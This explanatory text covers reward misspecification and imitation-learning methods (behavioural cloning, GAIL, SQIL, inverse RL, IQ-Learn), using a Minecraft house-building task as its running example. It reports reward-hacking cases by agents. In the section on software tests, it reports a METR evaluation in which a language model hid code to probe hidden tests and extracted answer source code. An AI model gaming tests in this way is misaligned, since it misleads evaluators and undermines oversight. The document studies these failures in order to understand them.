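Researchers call it *specification gaming* or *reward hacking* when an agent scores highly on the reward as written without doing what the designer intended. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, OpenAI researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would reflect progress in the race.

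In a boat-racing game, one agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It never finished the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Reappearing targets have the same effect here as a block that the agent can place again. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. If they are right, a designer cannot judge a reward just by reading it, because a point for each target may work on one track and fail on another.

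In a second case, researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, recover over time, so the agents learned to leave Protoss enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover, and damage them again.

In other experiments without the shaping, the agents' reward rose because they had learned to run outside the area where they controlled their units. The game's own computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers had thought the agents were learning to fight, and had to change the environment to prevent this workaround.

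In the third case, Baker and colleagues trained their VPT agent to imitate people playing Minecraft, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for obtaining items, including the crafting table a player needs to make a pickaxe.

Minecraft has a recipe book, where a player can click on an item to arrange the ingredients for it. The agent found that if it clicked on the crafting table and closed the inventory before the ingredients appeared, the table showed up in its inventory. The game did not count this as crafting, and the agent could not use the table, but the reward function still counted the table as obtained.

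Without a working table, the agent could not make even a wooden pickaxe, so it could not earn the later rewards. Baker and colleagues suspected that this was the main reason their general VPT model failed to learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe. They did not see the problem when they started from a version trained on the first few minutes of human games, in which players routinely make crafting tables properly. They attribute the difference to this version already being much more likely to craft a real table.

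Both models could have exploited the same flaw in the reward. Their behavior at the start of training seems to have determined whether they did. Dharna and colleagues add that once an agent often reaches the later rewards, the shortcut earns less overall, because a fake table gives one quick reward and makes the others unreachable. This suggests that human recordings can make a flawed reward less harmful, though this is only one case and the explanation is a hypothesis.

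Potential-based shaping would have removed any overall gain in reward from the fake table, as long as the game's real objective had its own reward. But an agent still learning how the game works would receive a bonus when the table appeared, and might take a long time to discover that the bonus brought no overall gain.

### Would a better agent be safer?

These failures can get worse as agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards across four settings: traffic control, a simulated epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger neural networks, training for longer or giving agents finer control over their actions. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but did worse at the real task.

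In one traffic simulation, the real aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with larger networks learned to block cars from joining the motorway from a side road. This let the many cars already on the motorway drive fast, which raised the average even though the blocked cars were stopped. In some of the experiments, performance on the real task fell sharply once the agents passed a certain level of capability, so a designer who had tested only weaker agents would have had little warning.

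Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in NetHack, where the task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier methods often failed. Klissarov and colleagues gave their agent additional rewards based on a language model's judgement of what counts as progress, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts.

The researchers found that the agent had done so while staying on the first level. It hunted, killed and ate a yellow mould, which made the character hallucinate. Every monster then changed its appearance at random at each step. Eventually a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. Earlier methods had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent did because it explored more of the game.

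The same could happen with a reward of one point per block placed. A beginner that can barely aim at a block will not discover that it can earn points by placing and breaking the same block repeatedly, so its score may rise as it learns to build. The designer may take this as evidence that the reward works. But a more skilled agent could place and break a block reliably every two seconds, and the reward would then favour doing that over building.

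Could a designer find a proxy that no agent can exploit? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. This is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose an agent can do only three things:

| Behaviour | True value | Proxy points |
|---|---|---|
| Build a good house | 1 | 180 |
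| Build a shabby house | 0.5 | 100 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks all three correctly, but it can misrank policies whose outcomes depend on chance. An agent that builds a good house 54% of the time and nothing otherwise has an expected true value of 0.54 and averages 97.2 proxy points. If it switches to building a shabby house every time, its proxy points rise to 100 but its true value falls to 0.5.

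The designer could fix this example by giving the shabby house exactly 90 points, which would make the proxy proportional to the true value. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. If the agent can choose only from a fixed, finite list of policies, other useful unhackable proxies exist. The proxy in the table is unhackable if the agent can choose only those three behaviours.

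The theorem shows that some change would raise the proxy and lower the true value, but training may never make that change, or the change may do little harm. In the table, building a good house every time earns the most proxy points, so an agent that found the best policy for the proxy would also satisfy the designer. The placing-and-breaking loop is much worse because it earns more proxy points than a good house. What the agent does when it maximizes the proxy matters more to a designer than whether the proxy is hackable in this strict sense.

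### Cheating on software tests

The same problem now affects how researchers measure the abilities of large language models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

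METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

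The result depended enormously on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those attempts as failures could understate a model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on the prompts and on how the tasks are worded.

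This was an evaluation, so it does not show which rewards OpenAI used in training or whether they caused the cheating. It does show that keeping an automatic score out of training is not enough to make the score trustworthy, and that someone still has to examine how the model got it. Unlike the CoastRunners boat agent, which received only a score and could not know it was in a race, GPT-5.6 Sol received written instructions and sometimes used methods that they ruled out.

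### A good house beside a ruined one

An agent can also build the house the designer wanted and do damage along the way. Suppose the reward favours a new house made of the same materials as its neighbours but has no penalty for damage. The agent could take apart the house next door and use its blocks, which are certain to match, instead of working out which of its own materials suit the village.

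This is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the reward does not account for and the designer would not want. A penalty for breaking village blocks would discourage this damage but not damage the designer failed to foresee, so researchers have looked for a general penalty that does not require listing each kind of damage in advance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) propose a penalty for side effects in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, based on the idea that damage usually makes some situations harder or impossible to get back to. A robot that moves a vase to another table can easily move it back, but if it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

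To measure this, they compare the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$. In one version, the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Let $N(x; y)$ be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$, and define how reachable $y$ is as

$$R(x; y) = \gamma_r^{\,N(x; y)},$$

where $\gamma_r$ is a number slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, falls as the route gets longer, and is 0 if there is no route. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

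$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

The agent then receives its normal reward minus $\beta\, d(s_t; s'_t)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Making a state *easier* to reach adds no penalty.

This works well for the vase but badly for the village, where the agent is allowed to reshape the ground but not to damage the houses. Relative reachability penalizes changes according to how hard they are to undo, and Minecraft's rules can make reshaped ground harder to restore than a damaged house.

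Suppose the agent chops an oak log out of a neighbour's wall. The log drops as an item, which the agent can pick up and put back in perhaps two seconds, or 40 steps. Now suppose the agent cuts into a stone hillside to make room for its own house. Stone broken with an ordinary pickaxe drops as cobblestone, a different block. To restore the hillside, the agent has to smelt each block of cobblestone in a furnace, which takes ten seconds, or 200 steps, even if the furnace and fuel are ready.

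With $\gamma_r = 0.999$, the reachability of the original arrangement of blocks is 1 before the agent changes anything. After the agent takes the log, it is $0.999^{40} \approx 0.96$, a loss of 0.04. After the agent digs out the stone, it is at most $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$, a loss of at least 0.18. The permitted digging therefore reduces the reachability of this arrangement more than four times as much as the forbidden damage does. These numbers are calculated from the rules of the game and an assumed value of $\gamma_r$, not measured in an experiment with the method.

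The designer could give more weight to states in which the village is intact, but would then have to specify what counts as part of the village and which changes to it are harmful, which is the work the method was supposed to avoid. Even with this weighting, the penalty for building a house across a neighbour's front door would be tiny, because the agent can undo the harm in seconds by removing its own wall.

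*Attainable utility preservation*, a related method, measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals instead of its ability to reach other states. The designer has to choose those goals, which raises the same difficulty again. If the chosen goal is collecting wood, for example, the agent's ability to achieve it may hardly change when the agent strips a neighbour's house.

A side-effect penalty also gives the agent no reason to build. In suggesting ways to check whether judges' answers make sense, Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to score badly on everything except causing the least harm. An agent that does nothing would do even less harm. Like shaping, the penalty needs a separate reward for the house.

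People have little trouble distinguishing between reshaping the ground and harming the village. A player who followed the task's rules might level a hillside and leave the wall next to it alone. A recording of their play would show the difference even if the designer never defined it in code.

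## How does an agent learn from demonstrations alone?

A recording shows one player in one village, but the agent has to act in villages that nobody recorded. Three families of algorithms are used to generalise from the recordings. *Behavioural cloning* trains the agent to predict the player's next action. *Distribution matching* trains it to end up in the same situations as the players and act as they did there. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the recordings. Behavioural cloning can learn without running the game, while most of the other methods need the agent to play it many times.

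### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats every recorded step as a labelled example, much as an image classifier learns from photos labelled "cat" or "dog". The screen image is the input and the player's action is the label. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, write the loss that training minimises as

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded steps, $s$ is the image and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the neural network. If the policy gave the player's action a probability of 0.5, the step adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gave that action a probability of 0.01, the step adds 4.6. (A policy with memory would also use the earlier images.)

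Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from Observation* that minimising this loss brings the policy's probabilities as close as possible to the demonstrator's. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.

To use this loss, the designer has to turn key presses and mouse movements into a list of possible actions. A key is either down or up, but the mouse can turn the player's view by any amount, both up or down (pitch) and left or right (yaw), so the designer can divide each direction into ranges. Suppose there are 11 ranges for pitch and 11 for yaw, which makes 121 combinations, and 20 keys and buttons. The full list then has

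$$2^{20} \times 121 \approx 127 \text{ million}$$

actions, about 20 times the number of steps in the whole house dataset. The designer can shorten the list by leaving out pointless combinations, such as walking forwards and backwards at once, or by predicting each key separately.

### One update on one image

Suppose ten recordings contain nearly the same image, a half-built wall with a gap in front of the player. Six players place a block and four turn right to look at the next wall. For simplicity, the policy can only place, turn or walk, and it starts by giving each action a probability of one third.

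The network computes a score for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that score. The loss falls fastest if each score changes in proportion to the share of players who took the action minus the policy's current probability. With a step size of 1, one update gives:

| Action | Share of players | Policy before | Change in score | Policy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
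| Place a block | 60% | 33% | +0.27 | 42% |
| Turn right | 40% | 33% | +0.07 | 35% |
| Walk forward | 0% | 33% | −0.33 | 23% |

The average loss on these ten steps drops from 1.10 to 0.94. More updates would bring the policy close to 60% placing and 40% turning, where the loss is 0.67. The loss can't go lower because the image doesn't show which of the two actions a particular player is about to take. In practice, the update changes the network's weights instead of the scores, so it also affects the policy's predictions for other images.

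### Why averaging fails

Instead of probabilities, a designer might have the network output one number per control and train it to minimise the squared error. The best output for each control is then the players' average. If turning right means a 30-degree flick of the mouse, the averages for the wall image are 0.6 of a right click and a 12-degree turn. Rounding 0.6 up to a full click makes the agent place a block while it turns. Each action was sensible alone, but no player did both at once. At a distance of three blocks, a 12-degree turn moves the agent's aim about 0.6 of a block to the side, so the block may land in the wrong square.

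A policy that predicts a probability for each action can represent the two options separately. The agent samples one action from these probabilities, so it places a block 60% of the time and turns 40% of the time.

To imitate the players, the policy must predict the controls together. Suppose that on a given image, players click 60% of the time and turn the other 40%. A policy that predicts the two controls independently will do both 24% of the time and neither another 24% of the time, so nearly half of its actions on this image will be ones that no player took. The designer can avoid this by treating each combination of controls as a single action, or by having the policy predict the click first and then the turn given the click.

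The agent also has to choose its actions at random according to the predicted probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. An average house takes 7,800 steps and about 180 right clicks, so if each click lasts one step, players press the right button on only 2.3% of steps. Unless the image strongly indicates exactly when to click, "no click" is always more likely, and an agent that always picks it will never place a block.

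Behavioural cloning also does not account for the consequences of actions. It trains an agent to predict which button players press for each image, but the loss does not penalise the agent for going where no player went, and small mistakes can lead it there.

### GAIL: matching the players' behaviour as a whole

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method, GAIL, that compares everything the agent does with everything in the recordings. They describe a policy's behaviour by its *occupancy measure*, which gives a weight to each pair of state and action according to how often the policy produces it:

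$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent that copies the players perfectly in the village but spends half its time in the forest has a very different occupancy measure from theirs.

Ho and Ermon point out that matching the players' occupancy measure exactly is impractical, because a finite set of recordings leaves out nearly all the states in a large environment, and exact matching would prevent the agent from ever visiting the missing ones. In Minecraft, that would rule out every new village. GAIL instead trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the agent's steps from the players'. The discriminator can generalise to new villages, but it isn't guaranteed to generalise well.

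Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the recordings. The objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the players' policy and $H(\pi)$ measures how random the agent's policy is. (Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the step came from the agent. Many later papers use the version here.) The optional last term encourages varied behaviour, but Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on all but one of their tasks.

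Training on the house task would repeat three steps:

1. The agent plays the game with its current policy.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of the agent's steps and the players' steps.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, using $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as the reward for each of the agent's steps.

Suppose the agent places a block in the middle of a neighbour's crops and the discriminator gives this step a probability of 0.1. The agent earns 0.11. If it places a block on its own wall and the discriminator gives that a probability of 0.8, the agent earns 1.61. An ideal discriminator would output

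$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

so a step three times as common among the players as with the agent would get 0.75. Once the agent's behaviour matches theirs, the output is 0.5 everywhere.

The discriminator's output is itself a proxy reward, so an agent could exploit the discriminator's mistakes. GAIL partly protects against this by continuing to train the discriminator on the agent's latest behaviour. If the agent finds a trick that never appears in the recordings, the discriminator can learn to recognise it.

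Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, most of them with simulated robots. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On Humanoid, where a simulated body has to walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task.

The size of GAIL's advantage over cloning depends on the set-up. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the tasks harder. With complete demonstrations, cloning is competitive with GAIL. The expert in these experiments was a program trained with the true reward, not a person.

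GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. Kostrikov and colleagues report that as few as 200 recorded steps were enough on most of the robot tasks, but the agent might take up to 25 million steps of its own. At Minecraft's speed, this is over 14 days of continuous play. Their version reuses old experience and needs about a tenth as much practice.

### SQIL: one point for recorded steps

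Reddy and colleagues wanted the benefits of GAIL without training a discriminator. Their method, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), gives a reward of 1 to every step in the recordings and 0 to every step the agent takes itself, regardless of what the step looks like.

An agent that earns zero for everything it does can still learn from this, because it also trains on the recorded steps. SQIL stores both kinds of steps in memory and draws half of each training batch from each. It estimates a Q-value for each action by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards

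$$r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad \text{where} \quad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

and $s'$ is the next state. $V(s)$ is a "soft" version of the highest Q-value in a state, and the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$.

Suppose the agent has wandered slightly off the players' path through the village. One step would take it back to a recorded situation with $V = 10$, and another would take it into the forest, where $V = 4$. Neither step earns any reward, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the first has a target of 9.9 and the second 3.96. The agent therefore learns to go back, whereas behavioural cloning gives it no incentive to do so.

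Reddy and colleagues tested this on Car Racing, a driving game where the agent sees only images. All the demonstrations started with the car facing along the track. In one condition, the agent's car started at right angles to it:

| Method | Average score, normal start | Average score, sideways start |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

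The cloned policy tended to drive straight ahead into the grass from the sideways start, while the SQIL agent turned back onto the road. SQIL had an advantage because it had practised from that start, and cloning has no way to use such practice. GAIL failed in both conditions, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images. The same problem could arise in Minecraft, where the agent also sees only images.

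A second experiment shows how much SQIL relies on practice. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, SQIL succeeded in 89% of attempts from an unfamiliar starting position. Its success rate fell to 12% when Reddy and colleagues removed the agent's own steps from the training data, and to 47% when they replaced those steps with random play.

The fixed rewards also become a drawback as the agent improves, because more of its steps resemble the players' but SQIL still labels them 0. If the agent copied the players perfectly, the same step would earn 1 in half the training data and 0 in the other half. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2023) warns that performance may collapse if training goes on too long. Reddy and colleagues saw no such damage when they stopped training once the loss had settled, but they did not prove that SQIL ends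 up matching the expert's occupancy measure.

### A third of the score with no demonstrations

The constant reward that took Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, to a third of an expert's score came from a test of GAIL. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every step, so that it could not learn anything. The agent's reward was then always

$$-\log(1 - 0.5) = \log 2 \approx 0.69.$$

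Ignoring the discount, an agent that survives for $T$ steps earns about $0.69\,T$. The agent therefore learned to stay up, which raised its real score to about 1,000 points. The algorithm beat behavioural cloning even though it had used no demonstrations.

A score of 1,000 on Hopper is therefore no evidence that a method has learned to imitate. A score close to the expert's is much better evidence, since the constant reward reached only a third of the expert's score. Researchers can check how much of a method's score comes from the demonstrations by rerunning it with a constant reward and comparing the results.

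The final reward of a successful GAIL run is also not enough to show how the agent learned. If the agent matches the expert perfectly, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and the reward is again $\log 2$ at every step. The agent learned from the demonstrations through the rewards it received earlier in training.

### The sign of the reward matters

The Hopper result is an example of a wider problem. GAIL's usual reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and most implementations give zero reward after the episode ends. The agent therefore has an incentive to prolong the episode, regardless of what the demonstrations show.

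Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny environment. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. An ideal discriminator would give 0.5 to the step from 1 to 2, two thirds to the step to the goal and zero to the step back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are

$$
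\begin{aligned}
\text{Expert:} \quad & 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78, \\
\text{Detour:} \quad & 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44.
\end{aligned}
$$

The detour earns more reward even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as something the expert never does. This is the same failure as the bicycle riding in circles, but here the reward comes from the discriminator instead of being written by hand.

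*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the same behaviour in a version of Lunar Lander that ends only when time runs out. From some starting positions, the GAIL agent hovered at the goal instead of landing. In the house task, players finish by pressing Escape. A GAIL agent with an always-positive reward would lose future reward by pressing it, so it might keep touring its house until time ran out.

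Using $\log D$ as the reward creates the opposite problem. This reward is always negative, so the agent can limit its total penalty by ending the episode quickly, which helps in tasks where reaching the goal ends the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) again fixed the discriminator at 0.5 and found that agents learned to complete some simple tasks without any demonstrations.

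*DERAIL* (2020) tests directly for this fault, using two versions of a small environment in which the agent can either keep going or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in preference for long or short episodes will do well in one and badly in the other.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. Then, if the expert finishes early, the agent can earn as much reward by finishing as by continuing. They tested this on a simulated robot arm, with demonstrations from people wearing virtual reality headsets. The agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations with this change, but failed completely without it, even when it had 600 of them.

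*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) found the same bias in a much larger study, which trained over 500,000 agents. In tasks where better agents survive longer, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives, which suggests that the agents were learning largely from the bias. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added Kostrikov and colleagues' change.

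Hopper scores can also mislead because they can depend on which version of the task is used. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares two popular versions using ordinary reinforcement learning. One well-known algorithm solved the first version but struggled with the second, and early termination did not explain most of the difference. A good imitation result on one version may therefore not carry over to the other.

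### Many rewards explain the same recordings

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the players were maximising some reward, but the recordings aren't enough to determine which one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem in 2000 (cited in Arulkumaran and Lillrank). The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy earns the same return under it, so the players' behaviour is optimal, but so is any other behaviour, including standing still.

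Less trivial rewards have the same problem. If a reward explains the recordings, so does the same reward doubled. Adding any potential-based shaping reward also preserves the explanation, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. These changes are harmless while the agent stays in the same environment, since they all lead to the same behaviour.

Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose no recorded player takes blocks from the neighbour's wall. They may care about the village, or they may have had enough blocks of their own. A reward that penalises damage fits these recordings, but so does one that only penalises wasted time. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour if the agent ran out of blocks, because only the first penalises taking them from the wall.

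*Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, narrows down the options. It assumes that players choose better actions more often but not always, with

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}.$$

The method picks the most random policy that fits the recordings, which avoids assumptions the recordings don't support. A reward of zero no longer works, because in an episode of fixed length it would imply that players press keys at random, and random key presses practically never produce a house.

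At the half-built wall, 60% of players placed a block and 40% turned, so the formula gives placing a Q-value $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than that of turning. But the Q-values could be 0.41 and 0, or 5.41 and 5, since both pairs give the same probabilities. Shaping likewise adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state. Burnwal and colleagues distinguish two ambiguities: several policies may fit the recordings, and several rewards may explain one policy. They say the maximum-entropy approach resolves only the first.

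The search for a reward can be written as

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

The algorithm looks for a reward $r$ under which the players do better than any other policy. The last term, $\psi(r)$, penalises some rewards, such as very large ones, which helps the algorithm choose between rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. Early methods were slow because they had to run reinforcement learning again for each candidate reward.

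Ho and Ermon proved that finding a reward with this objective and then training an agent on it amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, where $\psi$ determines how to measure the mismatch. They derived GAIL from one choice of $\psi$. GAIL trains the policy directly, without searching for a final reward.

### IQ-Learn: reading a reward off the Q-values

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, found a way to avoid training a reward and a policy against each other. They train a single network for the Q-values. The formula above turns these into a policy, and another formula turns them into a reward:

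$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

A Q-value is the reward for a step plus the value of what follows, so subtracting that later value leaves the reward. This subtraction reverses the update in SQIL.

Suppose that at the half-built wall the network gives placing a Q-value of 2.0 and turning a Q-value of 1.6, so the policy places a block about 60% of the time. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the next state is worth 1.5 after placing and 1.6 after turning, the rewards are

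$$
\begin{aligned}
r(\text{place}) &= 2.0 - 0.99 \times 1.5 \approx 0.52, \\
r(\text{turn}) &= 1.6 - 0.99 \times 1.6 \approx 0.02.
\end{aligned}
$$

Turning earns almost nothing by itself. Nearly all its value comes from what the agent can do next.

To train the Q-values, IQ-Learn maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)].$$

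The expression inside $\phi$ is the reward for a recorded step, so the first term favours Q-values that give the players high rewards. The second term lowers the value of the starting state. Without it, the network could increase the objective just by raising every Q-value. Adding a constant $c$ to every Q-value raises each reward by $(1-\gamma)c$, and the second term subtracts the same amount.

The penalty $\psi$ determines the function $\phi$. If the penalty is $\alpha r^2$, then $\phi(r) = r - \alpha r^2$, which discourages large rewards. The demonstrations alone don't determine a single reward, so the one IQ-Learn recovers depends partly on the designer's choice of penalty.

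IQ-Learn can run *offline*, using only the recordings, or *online*, adding experience from the agent's own play. Unlike behavioural cloning, the offline version uses the recorded next state as well as the action, so it learns something about the consequences of actions. Garg and colleagues report that it beat earlier offline methods with a single demonstration. On Atari games, the online version scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods did, with a third of the play.

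They also found that the rewards they recovered correlated strongly with the games' true rewards. This is encouraging, but researchers can only make that comparison in tasks with a known reward, which the village house task doesn't have.

### In what sense are these methods reward-free?

Behavioural cloning uses no reward. GAIL and SQIL train the agent on numbers that work like rewards, and IQ-Learn can produce such numbers from its Q-values. All three methods are still reward-free in BASALT's sense, because the numbers come from the recordings and a fixed rule rather than from a designer's definition of a good house. If the designer replaces the recordings with ones of a different task, the agent learns that task instead.

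A designer can still supply information about the task by accident. Choosing a positive reward for Hopper encourages the agent to survive, and choosing a negative one for a landing task encourages it to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues argue that GAIL users must know something about the true reward to choose the sign well, unless they correct for the bias it introduces. Tuning against a hidden score also supplies information about the task, and Orsini and colleagues used the true score to compare more than 50 design choices.

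### How the methods compare

Arulkumaran and Lillrank reimplemented six imitation algorithms, gave each the same tuning budget and tested them on simulated robots. GAIL, with later improvements, did well with every amount of data, and behavioural cloning was competitive when demonstrations were more plentiful. The comparison did not include SQIL or IQ-Learn. Burnwal and colleagues' 2025 survey calls cloning simple and effective but "very fragile", and likewise notes that enough demonstrations can make up for this, at a cost.

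These rankings may not hold for human demonstrations. In Orsini and colleagues' study, GAIL's usual reward worked best with human demonstrations, while a different reward worked best with demonstrations from trained programs. They conclude that testing only on demonstrations from programs can favour algorithms that do badly with human ones. BASALT's demonstrations come from people, and its agents receive images instead of exact readings of a robot's joints, so the robot results are weak evidence about which method would build the best house.

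| Method | What training aims for | Data from the demonstrations | Must the agent act while learning? | Role of reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Give the players' actions high probability | Images and actions | No | None | Ignores where actions lead |
| GAIL | Make the agent's steps indistinguishable from the players' | Images and actions | Yes, often for millions of steps | The discriminator supplies it | Hard to train on images; biased towards longer or shorter episodes unless corrected |
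| SQIL | Return to recorded situations and act as the players did | Images, actions and next images | Yes | 1 for recorded steps, 0 for the agent's | Good steps by the agent still earn 0 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Find a reward that explains the recordings | Images and actions | Usually, for each reward it considers | Inferred, then used for training | Slow; many rewards fit |
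| IQ-Learn | Find Q-values that imply both a policy and a reward | Images, actions and next images | Optional | Read off from the Q-values | The choice of reward depends partly on a built-in penalty |

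## Why do imitating agents drift away from the expert on long tasks?

Behavioural cloning trains an agent only on situations that players reached, but when the agent plays, its own actions determine what it sees next. If it places a block of a wall one square too far to the left, the resulting gap may not appear in any of the recordings. The agent's next prediction is then less reliable, and it may misplace another block. Researchers call this build-up of mistakes *compounding error*.

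### How fast can the cost grow?

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Write $J(\pi)$ for the agent's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. Let $\epsilon$ be the average chance per step that the agent would choose a different action from the expert, in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

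$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2.$$

A short argument shows where the square comes from:

1. The agent has at most $T$ chances to make its first mistake, so the chance that it has made one by any given step is at most $\epsilon T$.
2. Before its first mistake, the agent does exactly what the expert would do, at the same cost.
3. After its first mistake, assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every step.
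4. Each step therefore adds at most $\epsilon T$ to the expected cost, and all $T$ steps together add at most $\epsilon T^2$.

The extra cost does get this large on some tasks. For example, an agent with $\epsilon = 0.001$ in a 100-step episode might have a 10% chance of going wrong on the first step and no chance of going wrong after that. If a mistake on the first step ruins the whole episode, the expected extra cost is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, which equals $\epsilon T^2$.

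### One mistake per 10,000 steps

An episode of the house task can last 14,400 steps. Suppose the agent makes one mistake per 10,000 steps on average, which would be remarkably accurate. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, the share of full-length episodes without any is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{14{,}400} \approx 0.24.$$

The bound on the extra cost is $0.0001 \times 14{,}400^2 = 20{,}736$. An episode's total cost can't exceed 14,400, so the bound gives no information. For the bound to guarantee an extra cost of at most 1% of that maximum, the agent could make at most one mistake per 1.44 million steps. The entire house dataset has only about 6 million steps.

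A direct calculation gives a less extreme result. If the first mistake ruins every later step, the expected extra cost is at most about 6,770, or 47% of the maximum.

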